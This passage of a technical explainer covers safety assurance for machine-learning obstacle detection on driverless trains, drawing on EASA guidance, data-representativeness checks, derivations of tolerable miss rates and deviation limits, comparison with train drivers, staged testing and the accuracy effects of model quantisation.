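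The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits parameters measured on a continuous scale, such as the distance at which a person comes into view. For every distance, the assessor compares the share of encounters in the data set that begin within that distance with the expected share, and takes the largest gap. For 5,000 encounters, a gap of more than about 1.9 percentage points would be unusual if the set were representative. If 34% of the encounters begin within 200 m and the developers expected 30%, the set fails the test.

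Both tests assume that the encounters are independent. Forty staged encounters on one foggy morning share the fog, the stretch of track and perhaps the volunteers, so they provide much less information than forty foggy encounters spread over a winter. Counting individual video frames instead of encounters would make the problem far worse.

### Checks on the images themselves

A data set can have the right share of night encounters and still show every one of them at the same station. Nobody can list all possible backgrounds, so EASA also describes methods that work on the images directly:

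- Principal component analysis reduces each image to two or three numbers, which engineers plot as a point. Clusters and empty areas in the plot may indicate that data are missing. However, the method derives its axes from the images in the set, so a set with no snow at all may leave no visible gap.
- Entropy-based analysis measures how much varied information the samples contain. It can point to complex scenes that probably need more examples, but only if the engineers choose a suitable element of the image to measure.
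- Sample-wise similarity analysis compares one data set with another, such as the training set with the test set. Some similarity is desirable here, but near-identical images would mean that the two sets aren't independent.
- A distribution discriminator is a function that estimates how likely it is that a data set comes from the ODD. It should give a high probability for data from inside the ODD and a low one for data from outside. Engineers can check this without labelling any images, but the result depends on which outside data they choose. Telling a railway from a motorway is much easier than telling one regional line from another.

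EASA commissioned the MLEAP project to try out such methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out over two years. They tried promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), draws on over 80 references and identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness.

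The results were encouraging but did not produce a pass mark. The consortium found the methods useful for structuring an assessment and dismissed few of them. However, most tools were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and none could isolate any of the factors that influence these properties. Methods that worked on tables of numbers did not necessarily suit images, and the experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results. The consortium concluded that no single method is enough and that all need rigorous expert analysis.

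Expert judgement is also necessary because a statistical test can compare the data with an expected distribution but cannot establish that the expectation is right. If the developers wrongly assume that 20% of encounters happen at night, and exactly 20% of the encounters they collect are at night, the chi-square test shows a perfect fit, and it takes someone who knows the line to notice the mistake.

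The MLEAP Consortium recommends using both the ODD and the trained model to assess the data. Developers use the ODD to decide what to collect, then examine the model's errors to find what they overlooked. In the damage-detection task, for example, the target was 95% accuracy, and the consortium stresses examining how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed, because errors concentrated in one condition are a very different problem from errors scattered over all of them. If the train camera's misses cluster at one station, the cause may be something the ODD doesn't include, such as reflections from a glass platform wall.

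This is why objective DM-08 requires the applicant to reassess the ODD near the end of the work and confirm that the test set covers all of it. The applicant can finish this check only after the inference model passes verification on the vehicle's computer, because problems found there may also change the ODD.

### Validating one small domain at a time

Even with only five parameters, a train's full ODD is large. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) proposes dividing it into "micro-ODDs" and validating them one after another, starting with the simplest. Its example is a shunting locomotive that moves from one track to another in a simulation of the Munich North yard. The weather is sunny, the time is between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and the locomotive does not couple to other vehicles. Schäfer and Cichon split the route into four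 scenarios, each with a more complicated track layout than the last.

They also simplify the obstacles to plain cubes, because a list of specific objects, such as people, rabbits and fallen branches, can never be complete. The cubes' edges range from 0.5 m, the size of the smallest object the system must recognise, to 3 m, roughly the size of a freight wagon. The locomotive passes the test if it stops safely before a cube on its own track and drives past one on a neighbouring track. Eight scenario variations, each run with seven cube sizes (counting no cube as one size), made 56 test runs.

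The system under test, the open-source software KaITrain, groups the points measured by a laser scanner (lidar) into objects. Although it is not a learned obstacle detector, the results show why test conditions should cover the whole range of a parameter. KaITrain detected cubes smaller than 2 m but failed to detect larger ones, because its default settings did not group their points into a single object. A developer who assumed that large obstacles are easy to detect might have tested only small ones and missed this failure.

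Other faults lay outside the detector. The locomotive stopped for obstacles on the neighbouring track because its digital map had only 27 points for the 1.5 km route, too few to reproduce the curves. In the last scenario, with no obstacle present, it failed to stop at its destination because KaITrain had no function for stopping there. Testing the detector on stored images would not have revealed either fault.

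For the train camera, the first micro-ODD could be dry daytime encounters on straight track, which make up 9 of the 252 cells. Starting there makes failures easier to explain because few things vary at once. The approach is less convincing as a way to cover a whole ODD. All 56 runs were simulated, with one run per case, but a learned component needs many encounters per condition for a meaningful miss rate. Plain cubes are a reasonable substitute for obstacles when a laser scanner only has to detect that something is there. A camera model responds to colour, texture and shape, so its performance on cubes would be a poor guide to how well it detects people. Someone also has to show that the micro-ODDs together leave no gaps, including when the train passes from one to the next, which is the same completeness problem as before.

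### Easy conditions and the record of decisions

An obvious objection is that developers choose the conditions of their own tests. They know where their model is weak, and good weather is cheaper to film in. EASA's framework also lets them legitimately avoid difficult conditions by narrowing the ODD to the area where the model meets its requirements. EASA also suggests that developers could stop refining the ODD once the model reaches a required performance.

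Narrowing the ODD can make a train less attractive to operators. If a developer excludes night, the train is approved with a camera that can protect it only by day, which few operators would want. This discourages developers from excluding a condition only if the train can recognise that condition. If the ODD excludes glare and nothing on board detects glare, the train will keep running through it, and the exclusion will have improved the test result without making anyone safer. Developers can also improve the score without narrowing the ODD, by changing the proportions of conditions in the test set. Halving the share of night encounters, for example, leaves the ODD's ranges unchanged but still improves the score, as with the invented camera.

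The best protection against biased choices is to fix the test conditions, their expected shares and the minimum numbers before anyone sees a test result, and to have people outside the development team review them. The expected shares should preferably come from the railway operator, which has less reason to choose shares that favour the model. For representativeness checks, EASA similarly recommends that the applicant set the requirements for selecting a technique before choosing one, to avoid justifying the choice afterwards.

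Reviewers can do this only if they can see each decision and its consequences. In its September paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for, how the applicant selected the data, and which evidence needs independent assessment. A written record of the test conditions can answer much of this in advance. For the train camera, part of it might look like this:

| Condition | Decision | Reason | Decided by | Resulting limitation |
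|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, unlit track | Included, 20% of encounters | Incident reports from the line | Operator's safety manager | Results apply only to the headlights used in the test |
| Low sun on wet rails | Included at the reviewer's request | Drivers report strong glare on one section | Independent assessor | None if the minimum of 50 encounters is met |
| Snowfall | Included, partly with synthetic images | Too few real encounters in one winter | Head of testing and safety manager | No separate claim about snow until real data are available |
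| Fog, visibility under 150 m | Excluded | The camera cannot see far enough to stop the train from line speed | Safety manager | A visibility sensor must trigger a lower speed |
| Dirt on the lens | Excluded | A separate function checks the lens | System engineer | The train must not rely on the camera when the check fails |
| Children on the track | Included, with dummies only | Real tests would be dangerous | Safety manager and assessor | Results may not apply to running children |

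The last column is the most useful for the safety assessment because it lists the restriction, or the task for another part of the system, that follows from each exclusion or weakness in the data. If an exclusion has no entry there, the reviewer should ask what happens when the train meets the excluded condition.

Test conditions fixed beforehand must still be open to change, because developers learn from their tests. EASA describes the definition of the ODD as iterative. A team that excludes heavy rain after a poor result in heavy rain may have a sound reason, or it may only want a better result. The record should therefore also give the date of each change and the test results the team already knew at the time. If the team had seen results from the test set, the assessor can require a new test set.

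Reviewers may overlook the same conditions as the developers. For example, an engineer who has always worked on electrified main lines may not think of cattle on a rural branch line. Drivers and track workers from the line itself are therefore worth including, even if they know nothing about machine learning.

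## Setting the largest tolerable deviation

The largest tolerable deviation has to be based on the harm that additional misses would cause, which only a hazard analysis of the whole train can establish. A limit chosen because it sounds strict has no connection to that harm. If a train's camera misses 2.0% of encounters in the laboratory, a field miss rate of 3.0% might be too high on a fast line with many trespassers but harmless on a fenced line at walking speed. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) make the same point about aircraft in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Their hypothetical system uses cameras and neural networks to align an aircraft with the runway's centre line after touchdown. They argue that analysing a model in isolation is not enough, and that somebody has to connect its accuracy and its training and test data to the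 hazards of the whole system.

For the train camera, suppose the hazard analysis tolerates one collision with an undetected person in 100,000 operating hours. The train meets a person on the track once every 500 hours, which makes 200 encounters in that time. Nine out of ten misses do not lead to a collision, because the person steps aside or a second sensor triggers the brakes. It therefore takes ten misses to cause one collision, and ten misses in 200 encounters is a tolerable miss rate of 5.0%. (The same arithmetic with a target of one collision in a billion hours gives 0.0005%, which no field test could confirm.)

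The result depends heavily on the assumption that nine out of ten misses end harmlessly. If only four out of five do, the tolerable rate falls to 2.5%, barely above the laboratory result. Nine out of ten may well be too optimistic, because a person lying on the track is both hard to detect and unlikely to step aside, and fog that blinds the camera may blind the second sensor too. EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function for reliability to check that the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated. An assessor should examine the assumption about harmless misses at least as closely as the camera's test results.

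### EASA's nine steps

Objective SA-01 of EASA's concept paper asks applicants for a safety assessment that covers the aspects specific to machine learning. EASA gives a nine-step approach as an example, but applicants may choose another. Werner and colleagues point out that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on the tools and methods for meeting such objectives. The nine steps also suit the train camera.

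In step 1, the applicant describes exactly what the ML model's inputs and outputs are and what the conventional software around it does. In the train, the model receives images and draws boxes around people, and the post-processing reports a person when enough successive images contain a box. In step 2, the applicant lists the failure modes. The camera can miss a person, detect one too late, report one who isn't there or place one on the wrong track. Each failure mode needs its own metric and limit. A false alarm, for example, does not endanger anyone on the track, but it can cause hard braking that injures standing passengers.

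In step 3, the applicant chooses the metrics and makes a first estimate of the thresholds that the safety objectives require. For missed people, the metric is the miss rate per encounter and the threshold is the 5.0% from the hazard analysis. In step 4, the applicant converts the metric into the probability of the failure mode. If the laboratory encounters are representative, a miss rate of 2.0% means a 2.0% chance of missing the next person. EASA wants this estimate to be conservative, so an applicant with few encounters should assume a somewhat higher probability.

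Step 5 adds a margin for the generalisation gap. EASA expects applicants to quantify this gap with generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data. If the margin is too large to meet the safety target, the applicant has to constrain the training further or change the system design. The bounds assume that new data come from the same conditions as the test data, so they do not cover conditions that nobody could test. For the train camera, these might include running children and heavy snow. If such conditions made up 2% of all encounters and the assessors assumed that the camera misses half of the people in them, the overall miss rate would rise by 1.0 percentage point, and the assessors would reserve that amount.

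In step 6, the applicant repeats the translation into a probability with the margin included, which gives 2.0% + 1.0% = 3.0%. EASA's example does not mention a deviation limit, but what remains below the tolerable rate is the room for a worse result in the field:

deviation limit = tolerable miss rate − laboratory miss rate − reserve = 5.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 percentage points

The camera may therefore miss up to 4.0% of the encounters in its field test. The reserve is the least certain of the three numbers. If the assessors assumed that the camera misses everyone in the untested conditions, the reserve would double and the limit would fall to 1.0 point.

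Step 7 is to work out how post-processing changes the failure probability. The train camera's miss rate already includes this effect because it counts whole encounters. A developer with results only for single images has to calculate the effect.

In step 8, the applicant looks for parts of the ODD where errors are unusually frequent and proposes a remedy, such as changing the design or restricting use. For the camera, the obvious candidate is night, when the miss rate is 6.0%. Step 9 turns the results of the earlier steps into safety requirements. These might require that the camera miss at most 4.0% of field encounters and that the train run more slowly after dark.

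### From missed signs to missed images

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does such a derivation for a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The system uses the camera to detect No Entry signs and warns the crew when the aircraft approaches one. A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots also watch for the signs. The safety assessment allows a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. Since an aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

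The system has little time. The camera must detect the sign from no more than 85 m away, and at 30 knots a pilot's reaction time of three seconds and the braking distance use up about 66 m of that. The component analyses 12 images in the time available, and its post-processing confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It misses the sign if the model fails on 7 or more. If each image fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of missing the sign is

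P = Σ C(12, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*), summed from *k* = 7 to *k* = 12,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. P reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. The model may therefore fail on one image in eight, although the component may miss only one sign in 5,000.

Pai treats 0.124 as the largest tolerable error in operation and sets a stricter limit of 0.10 for the test. The error in operation may therefore be up to 2.4 percentage points higher than the test limit. Pai then applies a safety factor of one half, so the error estimated from the test data may be off by at most 1.2 points. Achieving this precision requires at least 26,393 independent samples. In the terms used for the train camera, a model that only just passes the test has a tolerable rate of 12.4%, a laboratory result of 10.0%, a reserve of 1.2 points and a deviation limit of 1.2 points.

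The weak point is the assumption that images fail independently. Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are correlated, but argues that the assumption does no harm if engineers use it only to set the requirement and not to verify it. To see why the distinction matters, suppose 12.4% of signs are so dirty that the model fails on all 12 images, and it never fails on the others. The model then meets the limit of 0.124 per image exactly, but the component misses 12.4% of signs, 620 times the target. Pai also requires engineers to verify the whole component on realistic sequences of images, which would reveal this failure, while a field test that compared only single images with the laboratory would miss it.

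*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) had arrived at a tolerable miss rate of 0.19 per image for nearly the same system. Most of the difference from Pai's figure comes from the post-processing, which confirms a sign after 5 detections instead of 6. Pai's model would allow about 0.177 at that setting. A developer can therefore raise the tolerable miss rate by five percentage points by changing one number in conventional software, but this causes more false alarms. Pai's calculation leaves out false alarms, and he concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

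A minor failure is also at the low end of the severity scale. EASA will at first accept only ML components with no part at assurance level A or B, the two strictest. It would therefore not yet accept the runway system that Paul and colleagues study, which they placed at level A for their research.

### Absolute and relative limits

The camera's limit of 2.0 points is absolute. A relative limit is a multiple of the laboratory result; for example, the field miss rate may be at most twice the laboratory rate. Both rules allow the train camera a field miss rate of up to 4.0%, but they set different limits for components with a higher or lower laboratory miss rate.

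| Laboratory miss rate | Field rate allowed by a fixed limit of 2.0 points | Field rate allowed by doubling | Field rate allowed by the safety target | Limit derived from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.5 points |
| 2.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points |
| 3.5% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 0.5 points |

A relative limit allows the largest deviation for the component with the worst laboratory result. If the field rate may be up to twice the laboratory rate, a component with a laboratory rate of 3.5% could reach 7.0% in the field, well above what the hazard analysis tolerates. The fixed limit of 2.0 points would also be unsafe here because it would allow 5.5%; it was set for a component with a laboratory rate of 2.0%. The assessors therefore have to recalculate the limit whenever the laboratory result changes.

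Assessors can decide whether the component is safe enough in the tested conditions by requiring a field miss rate of at most 4.0%, the derived limit. Comparing the field rate with the laboratory rate helps them judge how the component will behave in other conditions. A component whose miss rate rises from 0.5% to 4.0% stays within the limit but misses eight times as many people as the laboratory test predicted. Something absent from the laboratory is affecting it in the field, and until the developers identify the cause, they cannot know how the component will behave on another line or in another season. The assessment also relies on laboratory results for conditions too rare or too dangerous to try on a working train, and such a large discrepancy makes those results doubtful. It is therefore sensible to use the absolute limit to decide on safety and a relative limit, such as a doubling of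 the laboratory rate, to trigger an investigation.

### Limits for separate conditions

EASA warns that the errors in its nine steps are averages and that applicants should take this into account. An example shows why. Suppose the train camera performs exactly as well by day in the field as it did in the laboratory, but much worse at night:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Laboratory miss rate | Field miss rate | Deviation |
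|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0 |
| Night | 20% | 6.0% | 15.0% | +9.0 |
| All | 100% | 2.0% | 3.8% | +1.8 |

The overall deviation of 1.8 points is within the limit of 2.0, even though the camera misses about one person in seven at night. Good daytime performance offsets the night result in the overall figure but does not protect people who work on the track at night.

The remedy is to set a separate limit for each condition in which the hazard analysis expects a different risk. At night the camera's laboratory miss rate of 6.0% is already above the tolerable 5.0%, so the train needs another safeguard before any deviation is tolerable. Suppose the operator slows the train after dark, and 19 out of 20 misses then end without a collision. If encounters are as frequent per hour at night as by day, the tolerable night rate is 10.0%. Subtracting the laboratory rate and the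 same reserve of 1.0 point gives a night limit of 10.0 − 6.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 points. The day limit is also 3.0 points (5.0 − 1.0 − 1.0). The camera in the table would meet the day limit but clearly exceed the night limit.

Another advantage of separate limits is that a change in the mix of conditions does not affect them. If only the average were limited, a line where half of all encounters happen at night would use up 1.5 of the 2.0 points even if the camera had not become any worse.

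With too many limits, however, a sound component is likely to fail at least one by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent limits, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The assessors also need enough field encounters with each condition that has its own limit. A field test can probably support only a limit on the average and separate limits for a handful of conditions that the safety experts have named in advance.

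### The three principles of rail law

These derivations require the applicant to know what a miss leads to, and sometimes nobody does. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report on safe.trAIn, a German project that built an example safety case for a driverless regional train. They found that it may not be possible to determine clearly how some weaknesses of AI affect the safety of the whole train. For instance, it is hard to say how many more collisions would follow if a model became slightly less robust to changes in brightness. For such cases they, too, recommend leaving the threshold to a team of experts. The experts' judgement would be easier to defend if they could compare the component with something the railway already accepts.

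Rail law allows such a comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lays down a common method for assessing risk, and its first annex gives applicants three principles for showing that a risk is acceptable. They may use one or more of them:

- Following codes of practice. If recognised rules already control the hazard, compliance with them is enough. For ML obstacle detection no such rules exist, so this principle is of little help for the train camera.
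- Comparison with a reference system. The applicant shows that the new system is at least as safe as a similar one that experience has proved to be acceptably safe.
- Explicit risk estimation. The applicant calculates the risk and compares it with a target, as in the calculation that produced the tolerable miss rate of 5.0%.

The common methods may change. According to Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish Transport Agency, the Commission has presented a draft mandate for ERA to review them.

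The driver is the obvious reference system for a driverless train. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) sets out the legal argument. Tagiew and Balaji work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, part of the Federal Railway Authority, but their paper is not an official position. Under the regulation, a reference system must have an acceptable safety record, have functions and interfaces similar to those of the new system, and operate in similar operational and environmental conditions. Tagiew and Balaji stress the word "similar". The applicant can compare a camera with the driver one function at a time, beginning with obstacle detection, so the camera does not have to replace everything the driver does. They report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. If a system differs from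 the driver, for example because it uses laser scanners, the applicant must still show at least the same level of safety, using another reference system or one of the other two principles.

### What drivers see, and how fast they react

A comparison with drivers requires figures for drivers, and few exist. Railways rarely publish records of their drivers' errors. Tagiew and Balaji collected what was available, including these median distances at which drivers in German field experiments detected objects on the track:

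| Object | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle of 2 m², 30% contrast | over 750 m | 180 m |
| Rectangle of 0.4 m², 30% contrast | over 750 m | 60 m |
| Rectangle of 2 m², 8% contrast | 500 m | under 60 m |
| Rectangle of 0.4 m², 8% contrast | 240 m | under 60 m |
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | under 60 m |
| Person without a safety jacket | 240 m | under 60 m |
| Car | 300 m | under 60 m |

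A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 m to stop from 100 km/h. A typical driver at that speed cannot see a person in ordinary clothes early enough to stop, even by day and certainly not at night. Accident data from an undisclosed European region support this. Between January 2022 and January 2024, drivers there could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and only about 12% in all conditions.

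The Centre also commissioned new measurements in a project called ATO-Sense. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) put 43 qualified drivers into train simulators and recorded 711 reactions. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h, with different train protection systems or none. From time to time, a cube appeared on or near the track about 800 m ahead. It was 90 or 180 cm wide and bright orange, like a German railway safety jacket, or a duller brown. The drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw it. For each reaction, the researchers recorded the reaction time, the remaining distance to the cube and the time until the train would have reached it.

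Tagiew and Balaji consider reaction time the most informative of these measures, because each cube appeared suddenly at a known distance. They published the individual measurements as an open data set, but their paper gives no average reaction times. To use the data for a limit, an assessor would have to classify each reaction as in time or too late. If an object appears 800 m away and the driver of a train at 100 km/h reacts after 4 seconds, the train has covered 111 m. The remaining 689 m is enough, because the train needs 550 m to stop. At 160 km/h the same train needs about 1,400 m, so no reaction to an object 800 m away could be fast enough.

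Neither the cleaned data nor the project report contains the number of cubes that drivers missed completely, the figure an assessor would most like to compare with a camera's miss rate. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving this number from the raw data or from further experiments. The two simulators also displayed the cubes differently. A 90 cm object 800 m away should cover about 3.9 minutes of arc in the driver's field of view. It covered 3.8 in Berlin but 6.7 at DLR, so the DLR drivers had an easier task. Each of the 35 combinations of speed, size, contrast and protection system has only 15 to 25 reactions. The runs without train protection always came last, so their results may partly reflect practice or fatigue.

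### Objections to the driver as a standard

Drivers differ, so the limit depends on which driver the assessors choose as the reference. If they choose the median driver, they accept a camera that is worse than half of all drivers, but if they choose the best driver on a good day, they may reject a camera that would save lives. The regulation requires a reference system that has been proven in use, which suggests the drivers who run the line, with their ordinary tiredness and distraction, rather than volunteers in a simulator. The simulator drivers knew that cubes would appear, and in one set of runs they met eight in about half an hour. A real driver may go for months without seeing an obstacle and probably reacts more slowly when one appears. If so, a limit based on the simulator would be stricter than the regulation requires, though this error is on the safe side.

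The conditions have to match as well. The ATO-Sense cubes stood on straight, nearly level track, and the researchers did not vary light or weather. Other published figures come from Japan and Russia, where lines and trains may differ too much to meet the regulation's requirement of similar conditions. It is best to test the drivers and the camera on the same encounters. If drivers miss 2% of these encounters by day and 12% at night, and one fifth of encounters occur at night, their average is 4.0%. Using this average as the tolerable rate and subtracting the camera's laboratory rate and the reserve would give a deviation limit of 4.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 point. With separate limits, no deviation is tolerable by day, because the camera's laboratory rate and the reserve already add up to the drivers' 2%. At night the limit is 12 − 6 − 1 = 5 points, because the drivers miss so many encounters.

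It is debatable whether an applicant should be allowed to use all of that generous night limit. Railways today accept that a driver may fail to see someone in the dark, but this is partly because nobody could prevent it. If drivers fail to avoid 88% of collisions, as in the accident data, a camera could perform very poorly and still match them. Most of those collisions were probably unavoidable for any detector, because people stepped out too late or the train was too fast to stop. The assessors should therefore compare the camera and the drivers only in encounters where timely detection would have made a difference.

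The most serious objection is that drivers and trained models make different kinds of error. Drivers overlook things for many unrelated reasons, such as a glance at the timetable or a poor night's sleep, and the next driver will usually notice what the last one missed. A trained model that does not change in service always gives the same output for the same image, as Pai points out. If it fails to recognise a person in a grey coat against grey ballast, it will tend to fail in similar encounters on every train in the fleet. Two systems with a miss rate of 4% can therefore present very different dangers. The usual reply, that the regulation asks only for similar functions, settles the legal question but does not address this difference in danger. Separate limits for the conditions that the safety experts fear most help more, but only if someone has identified the relevant conditions, such as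 grey clothing against grey ballast.

Drivers also recognise children who look about to run, hear an impact and call for help, none of which appears in a comparison of detection. An applicant has to cover these functions separately, which the regulation allows because a reference system may cover only some of the hazards. For the train camera, it makes sense to use two principles together. The calculation from the safety target shows what the line can tolerate, and the comparison with drivers shows whether the new train would perform worse than they do. The lower of the two tolerable rates should set the limit.

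### Why the limit comes before the field test

Suppose the train camera misses 4.3% of people in the field test. The deviation is 2.3 points, so the camera fails. The team then rechecks the reserve and finds that untested conditions make up 1.4% of encounters instead of 2%. If the camera misses half of the people in those conditions, a reserve of 0.7 points is enough. The limit rises to 2.3 points and the camera passes.

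The new estimate may be correct, but nobody would have looked for it if the field result had been 3.9%, and nobody searched as hard for a reason to make the reserve larger. Every number in the derivation can be revised in this way, including the frequency of encounters and the share of misses that end harmlessly. Even a team acting in good faith can therefore reach almost any limit it needs once it knows the result. To prevent this, the assessors have to set the limit in advance, along with the metric, the confidence threshold, the expected shares of the conditions and how they will treat doubtful encounters, such as when a person leaves the track before the train could have stopped.

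The limit depends on the final laboratory result, so the team can set it only after obtaining that result. It applies only to the version of the component that was tested. If the developers retrain the model, they need a new laboratory result and a new limit before they take it into the field. A laboratory result that is too good by chance does not raise the highest field rate allowed. If the camera's true miss rate is 2.0% but the laboratory test shows 1.6%, the limit becomes 2.4 percentage points and the field rate may still be at most 4.0%. The error matters for conditions that the team tests only in the laboratory, because no field result corrects it.

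An assessor can accept a stricter limit at any time, even after the test, because the applicant gains nothing from it. This might happen when an accident elsewhere reveals a new hazard. A more generous limit needs new evidence. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that careless reuse of a test set can invalidate the guarantees about performance on new data, and the same problem arises with field encounters. Once a team has used its field encounters to revise the limit, it needs new ones to test the component against that limit. If the condition in question is snow, the team may have to wait until the next winter.

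## Testing in stages from simulation to the working vehicle

After setting the deviation limit, the team could mount the train camera on a working train and count the misses. If the field miss rate came out at 4.3%, above the permitted 4.0%, they would not know whether the lens, the on-board computer or conditions on the line had caused the extra misses. Testing in stages introduces only a few real parts or conditions at a time, so the cause of a drop in performance is easier to find. It also keeps an unproven component away from passengers and track workers until it has passed cheaper tests.

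| Stage | What becomes real | What stays controlled | Causes it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stored data | The recorded images | Everything else | Weak conditions, wrong labels | Any effect of the vehicle |
| 2. Simulation | Nothing, but outputs now steer a simulated vehicle | Scene, weather, timing | Faults in the vehicle's response | Differences between simulated and real images |
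| 3. Target computer on a bench | Computer and inference model | The images | Conversion errors, delays | Effects of the sensors |
| 4. Target computer with real sensors | Lens, image sensor, cables | The scene in front of the camera | Changed sensors, lost or late images | Vibration, weather |
| 5. Closed track or test flight | Vehicle, movement, weather | Which objects appear, and when | Mounting, vibration, dirt | The real mix of conditions |
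| 6. Shadow mode | Ordinary service, the public, the seasons | A human drives, unaffected by the component | A different mix, conditions missing from the ODD | Consequences of the outputs |
| 7. Supervised operation | The component's control of the vehicle | A human can intervene | Problems between component, vehicle and crew | Operation without the supervisor |

A later test stage can be less realistic than an earlier one in some respects. Recorded images are usually more realistic than simulated ones, but they do not change in response to the component's output. In a simulation, the train brakes when the component detects a person, and the next images reflect the train's lower speed.

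Engineers can use recordings from later stages in earlier ones to find where errors arise. Suppose the train camera misses 40 of 1,000 staged encounters on a closed track, twice its laboratory rate for the same mix of conditions. The engineers can run the recorded images through the trained model on the development computer. If the trained model also misses 40, the conversion probably did not cause the extra misses. If it misses only 22, most of the extra misses arise on the vehicle's computer. This works only if the train records the images exactly as the component received them, which takes a lot of storage.

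### How conversion changes a model

The inference model first runs on its intended hardware at the bench stage. By then engineers may have pruned it, lowered its numerical precision and moved it to different mathematical libraries.

Pruning removes the parts of a neural network that contribute least to its outputs, so that it runs faster and needs less memory. Engineers usually train the network further to recover the lost accuracy. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment in which pruning removed about 30% of the arithmetic from two standard image classifiers without a significant loss of accuracy; the error of one fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. However, they warn that it is difficult to show that a pruned model gives the same output as the original for every input. Average accuracy may stay the same while the model gets worse in a rare condition, so the team should compare the two versions in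 each condition.

Lower precision, or quantisation, replaces 32-bit numbers with a much smaller set of values, often 8-bit integers. A common rule for a number *x* is

stored integer = round(*x* / *s*) − *z*,

where *s* is the step between neighbouring values and *z* shifts the scale. With 8 bits and a range from −1 to 1, the step is 2/255, or about 0.008. The number 0.5 becomes 64, which converts back to 0.502. An error this small is usually harmless, but a network performs millions of such operations in sequence.

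The range matters as much as the number of bits. In static quantisation, engineers run sample images through the model and fix the ranges from the values they observe. If the sample for the train camera contains no night images, the ranges may not suit night-time values. Dynamic quantisation recalculates the range for every input, which takes extra time. Quantisation-aware training imitates the rounding during training. The model still loses some accuracy, but the loss occurs before the final laboratory test.

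A badly chosen quantisation range can disable a detector. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a cucumber detector that returned no detections after its conversion to 8 bits. Its last layer used a single scale, with a step of 7.71, for both box coordinates from 0 to 640 and confidence scores from 0 to 1. Even a confidence of 0.85 was 0.11 of a step, so it rounded to zero. Leaving the last layer unquantised solved the problem but reduced the speedup from 2.4 times to 1.4 times.

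A partial loss is harder to notice. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) ran the same 894 test images through a satellite ship detector before and after 8-bit conversion. Missed vessels rose from 267 to 394, and the share of vessels found fell from 83.8% to 76.1%. False alarms fell from 236 to 198, so a team that checked only false alarms would have thought the detector had improved. The converted model gave lower confidence scores to three quarters of the vessels that both versions found. When its confidence threshold was lowered from 0.30 to 0.10, it missed 17% of vessels, about as many as the original missed at 0.30, but it raised more false alarms.

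A threshold of 0.30 was not equivalent in the two versions, which complicates the rule that laboratory and field results must use the same threshold. If a team lowers the threshold after conversion, it should choose the new value on the validation set and then repeat the laboratory test.

Switching to a different mathematical library can change a model's outputs, even without pruning or quantisation. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Libraries use the order that runs fastest on their hardware, and they may also differ in their default settings or in how they treat the edges of an image.

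*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 models that ran on all the hardware platforms under study. Some differences came from the way platforms handle exceptional values, such as the result of division by zero, and others from the order in which parallel calculations finish. With identical inputs, one operation always gave the same result on NVIDIA hardware but gave three different results across 10,000 runs on AMD hardware. Engineers should therefore run the test set several times on the vehicle's computer, because a single run may not show every output the component can produce for an image.

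### EASA's checks on the conversion

Under LM-06, EASA requires the applicant to document any optimisation after training that may change the model's behaviour, such as pruning or quantisation, and to assess its effect. IMP-04 covers every transformation after training and the software and hardware that perform it. During implementation, EASA allows only optimisations that leave the model's behaviour unchanged within agreed tolerances; any others must go back to the learning process. EASA says the choice of arithmetic may be allowable at this stage, but the ship detector's loss would exceed any reasonable tolerance.

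The applicant sets those tolerances under IMP-01, along with requirements for the inference model's performance on the test set, its memory and its maximum execution time. For the train camera, the team might specify that no confidence score may shift by more than 0.02 and the miss rate may rise by at most 0.4 points. Like the deviation limit, the tolerances are of little use if the team chooses them after seeing the result.

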